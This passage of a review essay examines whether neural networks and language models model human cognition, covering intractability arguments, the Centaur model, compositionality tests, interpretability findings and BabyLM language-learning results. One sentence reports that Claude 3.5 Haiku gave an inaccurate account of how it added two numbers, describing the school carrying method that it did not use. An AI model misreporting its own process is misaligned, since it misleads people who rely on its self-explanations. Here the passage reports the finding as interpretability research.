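Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, go further. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that nobody will build a human-like mind by training on data in any realistic time. They call a problem tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which no computer could finish.

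They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person, and they make her job as easy as they can.

- Human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.
- She can collect as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as she has time for, with no errors in them.
- She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Her program must fit within some size limit, but she can buy more memory.
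- She only has to succeed some of the time, and her program only has to beat chance by a small margin.

Written out, the last condition is

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *A*(*s*) is what the program does in situation *s*, *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do there, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. If a person might do 5 of 100 possible behaviours, a random choice would be one of them 5% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*.

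The proof relies on an artificial puzzle. Someone receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding out which is true is intractable, given the standard assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution. The rest of the proof is by contradiction.

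1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that met her conditions.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no such learning method exists.

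van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however convincing it looks. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, which they regard as open-ended too.

The problem is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method for learning human behaviour need not work on the puzzle's strings. Human behaviour is highly structured, as when people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data a fast program could generate, including data designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic code.

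Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to a different task. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for ImageNet photographs", every step still works, and we get a proof that no network can learn to classify ImageNet. But in 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues trained one that did. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Defenders of the theorem could say that people can carry out any algorithm by hand, so human behaviour does include the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and a learner that sees the written steps has a much easier job. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, but his objection to the proof is decisive. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't settle whether a fast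 method can learn what people do.

Read this way, the theorem also weakens Chomsky's complaint. If no practical learner can learn everything, a network that learns English must have biases that suit English, and those biases could be part of an explanation.

van Rooij and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. They use sorting to make the point that Marr made with addition, that the right output doesn't reveal the procedure. Radboud University published a similar comparison with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone knew what caused them.

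### Centaur

The best test of this disagreement so far is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues transcribed 160 experiments into ordinary English, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. The data contained more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. The team started with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights, kept those weights fixed and trained an added set 0.15% as large. The loss counted only the tokens that recorded a person's choice.

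The team then tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not been trained on. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean, calculated from average loss) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made. The specialised models are existing psychological theories of particular tasks, such as prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles.

| | Average loss | Typical probability of the person's choice |
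|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on experiments that weren't in its training data. One was a version of a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and another had three options where the closest training experiments had two. After training, its internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing a similar task better than Llama's did.

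Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was getting its results without understanding the tasks. They chose the four tasks on which it predicted people's behavior best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and J to reject it. They changed the text of the tasks in three ways.

| What Centaur received | What happened |
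|---|---|
| The record of the session without the instructions | Beat the specialised models on all four tasks |
| The record with a false instruction always to answer J | Beat the specialised models on all four tasks |
| Only the sequence of keys the person had pressed | Beat the specialised models on two of the four |

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Some of their results support this much better than others. The false instruction is a weak test because Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, not to follow instructions, and the record after the instruction still showed which keys the person had pressed. If someone is told always to press J and keeps pressing other keys, a good model should predict that they will continue. Removing the instructions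 is also inconclusive, because the record still mentions trees, gardens and points.

Centaur's success with only the sequence of keys is harder to explain away. Without any information about trees, gardens or points, it still predicted people better on two tasks than theories written for those tasks. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur beat specialised models when given no task description, but did worse than them on other tasks without the history of choices. People do tend to repeat and alternate their choices, and the specialised models may have neglected these habits. But a model can outperform them by using these habits without capturing how anyone thinks about the trees. The tests on new experiments don't rule this out, because people may repeat themselves there too.

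However, Centaur predicted people significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it wasn't relying on the sequence alone. In *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the wider programme but do "shift the burden of proof".

Other tests bear more directly on mechanisms. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics complain Centaur recalls far too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also found its short-term memory and reaction times unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Most people can hold only about seven digits in memory, the limit that George Miller made famous. A transformer can look back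 at every digit in its input, so nothing in its design would impose that limit. As Marr suggested, such a failure at the edge of an ability reveals more about the procedure than thousands of ordinary successes. *Centaur: A model without a theory* complains more generally that such a model lacks even the most basic constraints on human thought.

How damaging this is depends on what Centaur was meant to do. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that its makers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition and toned down that claim when they published. He thinks it leads to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether matching people's choices is evidence that a model shares their mechanisms. In the published version, Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn the model into a theory.

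They also give an example of how that might work. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved each one. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the data and suggested that people count the approvals and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the original study's theories, but much worse than Centaur. The researchers therefore looked at the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer approvals but a more reliable expert behind it.

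So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. Suppose only the best of four experts approves product A, while the two least reliable approve product B. By a simple count, A scores 1 and B scores 2. If each expert counts half as much as the one ranked just above, A scores 1 and B scores ¼ + ⅛, or 0.375. An average that gives the count a quarter of the weight is 1 for A and about 0.78 for B, so the model predicts that the person will choose A. The new model predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and anyone can read how it works.

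This is a good answer to the charge that prediction is useless for explanation. But the explanation is in the small model that the researchers wrote. They used Centaur to find that there was something left to explain, and it could serve that purpose whether or not it thinks like a person. Griffiths, who also worked on Centaur, wrote with his colleagues in the 2025 paper on symbols that training language models on human choices doesn't guarantee insight into cognition.

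### Intelligence without a required mechanism

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. They hold that general intelligence means breadth and depth of ability, and that it doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything or a resemblance to human thought. They point out that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains.

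Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. Part of this disagreement is over what "intelligence" means. If we define it by its mechanism, then "intelligence requires symbols" may be true by definition, and no machine could be evidence against it. Chen and colleagues' definition at least lets us test Newell and Simon's hypothesis, since we can first find out what a system can do and then look for symbols inside it.

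The reply is stronger as a warning about untested cases. A machine that works differently from people may have only some of the abilities that go together in them, so its success on one set of tasks is a less reliable guide to how it will do on another. For example, nobody would have guessed from KataGo's record against people that it was weak against rings of stones.

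## Whether trained networks combine known parts systematically

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is a gap in an otherwise superhuman ability. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so human thought has no gaps of this kind. Researchers can test a trained network for such gaps by giving it familiar parts in new combinations. If it passes, they still have to find out whether it has learned something like symbols or gets the right answers in another way.

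### The "jump" test

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks on SCAN, a made-up language of about 20,000 commands. Each command stands for a series of actions. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "walk left and run" means LTURN WALK RUN. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command one word at a time, as most language networks did before the transformer.

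When Lake and Baroni trained a network on a random 80% of the commands, it got over 99% of the rest right. But nearly all of the rest closely resembled commands it had already seen. For a harder test, they trained a network on "jump" by itself and on combinations of all the other commands, then tested it on combinations that included "jump". The best network got 1.2% of these right. A person who understands "walk twice" and then learns the verb "jump" will understand "jump twice" immediately.

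When Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" in the same way, accuracy was about 90%, probably because the training data included the action LTURN in commands like "walk left". The network could use an action in new combinations if its training had included that action in other combinations, but not if the action had appeared only on its own, which is the sort of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn expected.

The best systems can now pass SCAN. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones, and the model got at least 99% right on every version of the test. Because the researchers supplied the method, this shows that the model could follow a systematic procedure, but not that it would have found one. Networks still fail related tests, and *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) cites several in which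 accuracy falls substantially when familiar words appear in new contexts or in longer sentences.

### A language of coloured discs

Lake and Baroni later tried to train a network to combine parts. They called their method, published in *Nature* in 2023, meta-learning for compositionality. Each training problem is a tiny new language in which nonsense words stand for coloured discs, as in this example.

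| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| fep | blue |
| kiki | green |
| dax blicket | red, red, red |
| fep blicket | blue, blue, blue |
| kiki blicket | ? |

"Blicket" evidently means "three times", so the answer is three green discs. "Kiki" appears only by itself in the examples, just as "jump" did in SCAN's training commands.

A program joins the query and the examples into one string, and a transformer learns to produce the right discs. The meaning of "blicket" may change from one problem to the next, so the network can improve only by getting better at working out meanings from the examples. After 100,000 such problems, the weights stay fixed, and the network has to handle each new language by in-context learning.

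The test languages contained three operations, given English names here. If "dax" stands for a red disc and "fep" for a blue one, "dax thrice" gives red, red, red, "dax surround fep" gives red, blue, red, and "dax after fep" gives blue, red. On Lake and Baroni's queries, the network trained only on correct answers made no mistakes. People, who had no special training, were right about 81% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 58% of the time. Another version of the network, whose training included the kinds of mistakes people make, was right about as often as people were. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

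### New queries for the same network

Goodale and Mascarenhas gave 100 new queries to the network that had made no mistakes. They generated the queries with Lake and Baroni's own program, kept the same examples, and tried every assignment of words to colours. Which word stands for which colour shouldn't matter, just as it doesn't matter to an English speaker whether a piece of furniture is called a "sofa" or a "chesterfield".

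| Result for the query | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| Right under every labelling | 51 |
| Right under some labellings | 24 |
| Wrong under every labelling | 25 |

The 24 mixed results are the clearest evidence against the network, because no consistent way of grouping the words explains why the answer should depend on which word means blue. Where the network was wrong under every labelling, it might have been consistently grouping the words in a way the researchers hadn't intended, since the queries contain no brackets.

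One of the failures was "dax surround kiki after kiki thrice". If dax is red and kiki is green, "dax surround kiki" gives red, green, red, and "kiki thrice" gives three greens. "After" puts the three greens first, so the right answer is green, green, green, red, green, red. The network gave the right answer under 46% of labellings. Under another 24%, it gave an answer that Goodale and Mascarenhas explain by a different grouping of the words, and under the remaining 30%, its answer fitted no grouping. Yet it had correctly answered Lake and Baroni's own query, "kiki surround kiki after kiki thrice".

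Accuracy on this query also depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the examples. It was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples, at Lake's suggestion, overall accuracy rose to 64%, but yellow still had the lowest accuracy, at 41%.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with "repeat *n* times". Every operation in training had produced between two and eight discs, and the network failed when *n* was 9. Memory can't fully explain this, because the network also failed when *n* was 1 and it only had to return its input. Outside the trained range, it couldn't even copy an answer that was already among the examples. New networks trained without any rules of length four couldn't reliably repeat something four times, although their training included lengths three and five. Marcus had found a similar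 weakness in his much simpler network, which learned to copy even numbers but not odd ones.

In an earlier critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) also question the original scores. They compared the training languages with the 200 used to check the network, ignoring the specific words and colours. For 179 of the 200, the same combination of operations had appeared in training, so the network could have recalled it and filled in the new labels. In the language where it did worst, the network answered only 41% of queries correctly and often confused "twice" with "thrice". The only example of "twice" in that language also contained "thrice".

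Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on their new queries. People would surely get some wrong, but it is hard to believe that they would do much worse when the new colour was yellow, or that they could repeat a disc three or five times but not four.

Their other objection is that even a perfect score wouldn't have supplied the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Lake and Baroni don't show that their training guarantees a network without gaps, or say why it would produce one. They could reply that a network need only be as systematic as people are in practice, but matching people's answers is a kind of imitation, and the challenge is about the system that produces the answers. Woydt and colleagues suggest that contradicting Fodor and Pylyshyn would take a training method that reliably produces systematic networks, not just one such network.

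All these failures come from a small, specialised transformer whose vocabulary is limited to a handful of nonsense words and colours and can't be extended after training. We can't infer from them how a current language model would do on the same queries, and GPT-4's score is from 2023.

Some newer models do well on other tasks that depend on structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, on problems that a program had generated from rules. It scored above 96% on arithmetic, predicting the output of short programs, changing the tense of sentences and turning statements into questions. It scored 94% on putting sentences into the passive and 76% on syllogisms. These tests didn't check whether relabelling the parts would change the answers, so they don't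 repeat Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiment on a larger model.

### Swapping one role for another

Even perfect answers wouldn't show how a network produced them, so researchers also study the network's internal activity. At each layer, a transformer represents each token as a vector. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read a property from these vectors, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. But a network may contain information that it never uses, so researchers also change the internal activity and check how the output changes. In patching, they copy activity from one run of the network into another. In ablation, they disable part of the network.

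In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used both methods on Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Llama had to continue patterns of the forms ABA and ABB, which Marcus had played to infants as syllables like "ga ti ga". The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. Llama got 95% right. The table shows two simplified prompts, each with one complete example instead of two.

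| Pattern | Complete example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | moon fork moon | lamp rose | lamp |
| ABB | fork moon moon | rose lamp | lamp |

Both complete examples end in "moon", but that last "moon" has role A in the ABA prompt and role B in the ABB prompt. Yang and colleagues copied the activity at this word from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activity represented only the word "moon", copying it would change nothing. The same is true if it represented the answer, because the answer to both prompts is "lamp". But if it represented the role, Llama should now treat "lamp rose" as the start of an ABB pattern and answer "rose". They measured the effect as

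*s* = (*r*′ − *l*′) − (*r* − *l*)

where *l* and *r* are the scores that the model gives to "lamp" and "rose" before patching, and *l*′ and *r*′ are the scores afterwards. If "lamp" falls from 5 to 3 and "rose" rises from 2 to 6, then *s* = 3 − (−3) = 6.

Large effects came from a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. Yang and colleagues describe three steps.

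1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words in an example. If the third word matches the first, they mark it as A, and if it matches the second, they mark it as B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use these marks to predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

When Yang and colleagues disabled the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same effect.

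This is good evidence that Llama learned to bind variables without anyone building that mechanism in. The variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the heads that handled roles also carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues call the heads "necessary", but disabling them shows only that Llama needs them for this task, not that every system needs something like them.

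### How varied data produces roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns to find out why such mechanisms develop. They then changed the internal representation of a word's role from A to B, or from B to A, and measured how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. This "flip rate" should be high if the network uses roles.

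| Training | Flip rate when the network first reached 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 words, 2 patterns | 0% |
| 100 words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more words, 2 patterns | close to 100% |

The networks trained on 100 words and two patterns answered new prompts correctly, but changing the role had almost no effect, so they seem to have been doing the task without a general representation of roles. They developed one with much more training.

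Li and Webb also trained networks on prompts in which half the words always had role A and the other half always had role B. With a vocabulary of 100 words, these networks did well on ordinary test prompts but failed when the words swapped roles. The networks had learned to tie each word to its role, which an ordinary test couldn't have revealed.

The transformer's design was not essential. Li and Webb removed several features that might help a network learn symbols, and then removed attention. The resulting plain network took about twice as long to train, but its flip rate reached 100% in all five runs.

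These experiments suggest how training might enforce systematicity. When the data are varied enough, shortcuts based on particular words fail, and training keeps the solution that works for any word. But Li and Webb designed their data to make such shortcuts fail, and it is not yet known whether ordinary text does the same for most of what people can say. Li and Webb's transformers had only the first of Llama's three steps and applied the pattern by a different method, so networks with the same ability can differ in mechanism.

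### Tensor products that no one designed

Smolensky showed in 1990 that a designer could give a network structured representations by using tensor products to bind fillers to roles. He also suggested that networks might one day learn such representations themselves, and he later worked with McCoy and others to look for them in seven language models.

McCoy and colleagues build a separate model that represents its input explicitly with tensor products. They adjust its filler and role vectors until its output is as close as possible to the vectors inside the network, then replace the network's vectors with that output. If the network still gives the right answers, the tensor products have captured the information it uses. When they did this for every layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any of the six tasks. A version that recorded which words were present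 but not their positions did much worse.

If the tensor products are right, researchers should also be able to edit one part of a representation. To change the list Q, M, Z into Q, M, U, for example, they subtract "Z in third place" and add "U in third place":

*v*(Q, M, Z) − *v*(third: Z) + *v*(third: U) = *v*(Q, M, U)

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, and the edits had the intended effect 90% of the time on average. In one example, after the model had read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then continued as if it had read about polite economists.

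The edits bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that John isn't a real part of a tensor product, because they show that changing John's contribution to the sum would predictably change what the network does. A defender of Fodor could answer that each edit alters every number in the vector, so there is still no separate symbol for John. That may be so, but then it is less clear what a separate symbol would add to the explanation.

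McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the networks store each combination, such as "cats-as-subject" or "cats-as-object", as a separate item. They fitted the tensor-product model without some combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject, and then checked whether it could predict the network's representations of them. If the network stored each combination separately, the model could place the missing words only by chance. With three missing combinations, it would be right one time in six (3 × 2 × 1), or about 17%. The model did much better than chance for nearly every network, and for GPT-OSS it did so on every task except arithmetic.

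That is strong evidence against a mere list, but the researchers hid these combinations only from the tensor-product model. The network's training data probably included them, so the network may represent familiar combinations in an orderly way and still fail on new ones. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks whose training data included "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form orderly representations only for the combinations in its training data.

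The structure is also imperfect. In one test, a decoder was trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors for the full stop at the end. It got 71% of the sentences exactly right from those vectors, but 96% from tensor-product versions of them, even though it was trained on the originals. McCoy and colleagues conclude that such networks only approximate symbol systems. That fits the evidence, though the researchers chose which roles to look for and used tasks with very regular structure.

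### One representation for many questions

Newell and Simon thought that many different processes should be able to use the same symbol. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar in Claude. They developed a way to identify the representations the model could put into words at a given moment, and call these the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use the same representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

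If a network stored each answer separately, it would need thirty entries to answer three questions about ten countries. With shared representations, it needs only ten country representations and three operations, and adding a representation of another country lets it answer all three questions about that country. This would explain why a model that can answer one question about a country can usually answer the others.

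When Anthropic's researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still produced fluent, grammatical text and could recall simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. So Claude's systematic grammar doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. Because Anthropic was studying its own model, replication by other groups would be especially valuable.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of which information in the brain becomes conscious. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed one version of the theory and wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with Anthropic while its researchers were still revising their report. Whether Claude is conscious is a separate question from whether it uses one representation for many purposes.

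### Arithmetic by shortcuts

Other researchers have looked for a general procedure inside language models and found a collection of shortcuts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined the units that several models rely on for simple sums. Each important unit responded to a rough pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. No unit did the whole addition, but together they explained most of the models' accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they distinguish from both memorisation and a proper algorithm.

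In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, while another works out that the sum ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which reflects how people write about addition rather than the procedure Claude used.

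This method is also more general than a simple table of answers, because a table of last digits needs only a hundred entries and works for numbers of any length. The model had learned a reusable part, though a teacher would have chosen a different one.

These findings do not contradict the evidence for roles. A model may represent the position of each number in an orderly way and still use shortcuts to calculate with those numbers. It may therefore use symbols in some steps of a task and not in others.

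### What would settle the two questions

To test behaviour, researchers could give people and the best current language models the same newly invented languages, try every assignment of words to meanings, and include rules that extend to lengths beyond those in the examples. They could then check whether success on one arrangement of the parts predicts success on the others. The models would be behaving systematically if their mistakes depended on length and difficulty, as people's do, but not if they also depended on which word meant yellow.

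To test for such a mechanism, researchers need a model whose training data are public, so that they can find combinations that don't appear in the data. If the model handles these combinations correctly, represents them as tensor products predict, and fails when researchers remove the roles, then training would have produced a symbol-like mechanism that the model uses for new combinations. If the model still succeeds without the roles, and a set of shortcuts predicts both its right answers and its mistakes, that would be good evidence that the mechanism is absent. To fully meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, researchers would also have to show that training on ordinary text consistently produces this mechanism across networks, and explain why.

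## Whether language can be learned without inborn grammar, and from how much data

Hardly anyone still disputes that language models write fluent, grammatical text, even though their designers built in no grammar. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) note in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a few years ago one could still deny that the models "really" learn language, but that nobody can now reliably tell the best models' text from people's.

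So a learner without inborn grammar can learn grammar from enough text. Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about whether such a learner could do so from the little that a child hears. Much of the dispute over language models comes from confusing these two questions.

### Piantadosi's argument

*Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) draws the boldest conclusion. Linguists had been arguing over the chapter since a draft appeared in 2023. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition had said that a learner must start with certain principles. "Island constraints", for example, are supposed to explain why English speakers can't ask "Who did you see Mary and?" Engineers put no such principles into language models, but Piantadosi thinks the models capture almost all the key phenomena.

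In early 2023, he asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question. It answered "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?" This follows Rule B, which moves the "is" of the main clause, rather than Rule A, which moves the first "is". One answer is weak evidence, but GPT-OSS later turned statements into questions almost without error. Some linguists had presented the need for inborn constraints as provable. If they meant that no learner could find grammar without such constraints, a single learner that did so refutes that claim.

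Piantadosi also regards a trained model as a theory of language. He compares training to the work of a physicist who doesn't know whether a force weakens with distance *r* or with its square, and who writes one formula to cover both:

*F* = α/*r* + (1 − α)/*r*²

At *r* = 2 the formula gives ¼ + α/4. If the measured force is ¼, then α = 0 and the inverse-square theory is right, so fitting one number has decided between two theories. Training a language model fits billions of numbers. The physicist knew beforehand what α = 0 would mean, but nobody knows what most of a model's weights mean, so critics complained that the model explains nothing. Piantadosi answers that language, like the stock market, may have no explanation simple enough for people to understand.

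Rawski and Baumont object that a model can behave like people without working like them. Piantadosi agrees, but says that science rarely proves theories and that good predictions make a theory more likely to be true. This is right, but a prediction supports a theory less when rival theories make it too, and Chomsky's theory also predicts that people will speak grammatically.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) give the most serious reply in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, which is that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do. They call children's fluency after so little exposure "the central mystery" of the subject. Piantadosi concedes that the models of the time had at least a few thousand times as much data as a child. He suspects that most of it went into learning about the world, and he denies that a learner with few constraints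 must need a lot of data. Each bit of information can halve the number of candidate grammars, so 30 bits could pick out one grammar from 2³⁰, or about a billion.

The arithmetic is right, but a sentence helps a child choose between candidate rules only if it fits some of them and not others. "Is the dog hungry?" fits both rules, so hearing it more often doesn't help.

Kodner and colleagues also suggested that any biases engineers add to make networks learn from less data would be a form of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's name for the inborn part of language. Piantadosi replied that such biases would count as Universal Grammar only if they were specific to language and had the form Chomsky described. His argument is stronger. Every learner has some bias, so if any helpful bias counted as Universal Grammar, nobody could deny that Universal Grammar exists.

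In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Futrell and Mahowald call it short-sighted to dismiss language models as irrelevant to the study of language, but they also want to keep linguists' work on structure.

### How much more text a model gets

The table compares three amounts of training text with the 10 million to 100 million words that Griffiths and colleagues give for a person. It counts a token as three-quarters of a word.

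| Training text | Words | Times a person's 100 million | Times a person's 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 300 billion tokens | 225 billion | 2,250 | 22,500 |
| Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.05 trillion | 10,500 | 105,000 |
| LeCun's figure for a recent model, 20 trillion tokens | 15 trillion | 150,000 | 1.5 million |

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do. At that rate, a child would need 1.5 million years to hear 15 trillion words.

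These ratios are weak evidence of how much text a model needs to learn grammar, because a large model also learns chemistry, computer code and dozens of languages from the same text. A 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on 10 million to 100 million words learned most of the grammatical features it tested. To measure the amount needed for grammar, researchers have to train models on about as many words as a child hears.

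### The BabyLM competition

In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a further track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese. The rules now allow ten passes over the text but, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, set no limit on computation.

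The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues collected results from the first three rounds and related studies.

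| Model | Training words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| One person | – | about 90% |

GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next token and to fill in a hidden token from the words on either side. It has the best BLiMP scores in the comparison. Both 2025 winners refine its design by hiding easily guessed tokens less often.

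Training on ten times as much text cut GPT-BERT's error rate from 19% to 14%. If the next tenfold increase, to a billion words, cut it in the same proportion, it would fall to about 10%, which is about one person's error rate. This is a guess from two data points, but it suggests that models may need roughly ten times a person's 100 million words to match a person on everyday grammar, far less than 150,000 times.

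Models trained on about as many words as a child hears do much worse on the rarer constructions that are central to the debate over whether children need inborn grammar. GPT-2, trained on 10 million words, scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a 2026 set of minimal pairs that tests these constructions. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and did no better there when trained on 50 million words.

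Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network and a transformer on 9.6 million words of recorded conversations with children, and neither learned to follow Rule B. Lan and colleagues (2024) tested the same two networks on long-distance dependencies, including questions whose opening phrase is the object of two later verbs, such as "Which report did you file without reading?" and "Which book did Kim buy and Lee read?" The networks could barely tell correct sentences of these kinds from incorrect ones.

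The training conditions were more generous than a child's in several ways. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion words in total, whereas a child hears each remark once. Only 58% of the second round's text was transcribed speech. GPT-BERT's developers also replaced two-thirds of the standard text with educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style prose written by another language model. That model had trained on far more text than any child hears, and GPT-BERT may have indirectly learned some of what it knew.

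These results support the conclusion that large amounts of text can substitute for an inborn bias, which refutes the claim that no learner can acquire grammar without one. Whether children have such a bias remains open, because no network has yet learned a child's grammar from as few words as a child hears. Bazin and colleagues add that the failures of current networks don't prove that children have one, since a better network might succeed.

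### Languages that nobody could speak

With so little text, a model's results depend mostly on its inductive bias. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) warns that anyone who uses such a model to explain human language must justify that bias separately. One way is to test whether networks easily learn the same languages as people, which Chomsky and his co-authors had said they don't.

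In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by altering the BabyLM text to create three kinds of language that no human community could plausibly speak. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each language, with five different random starts.

- *Shuffled.* The tokens of each sentence are in a different order. In one version the order is random every time, in another it depends only on the sentence's length, and in others the shuffling stays within groups of three, five or ten tokens.
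- *Reversed.* All or part of each sentence runs backwards.
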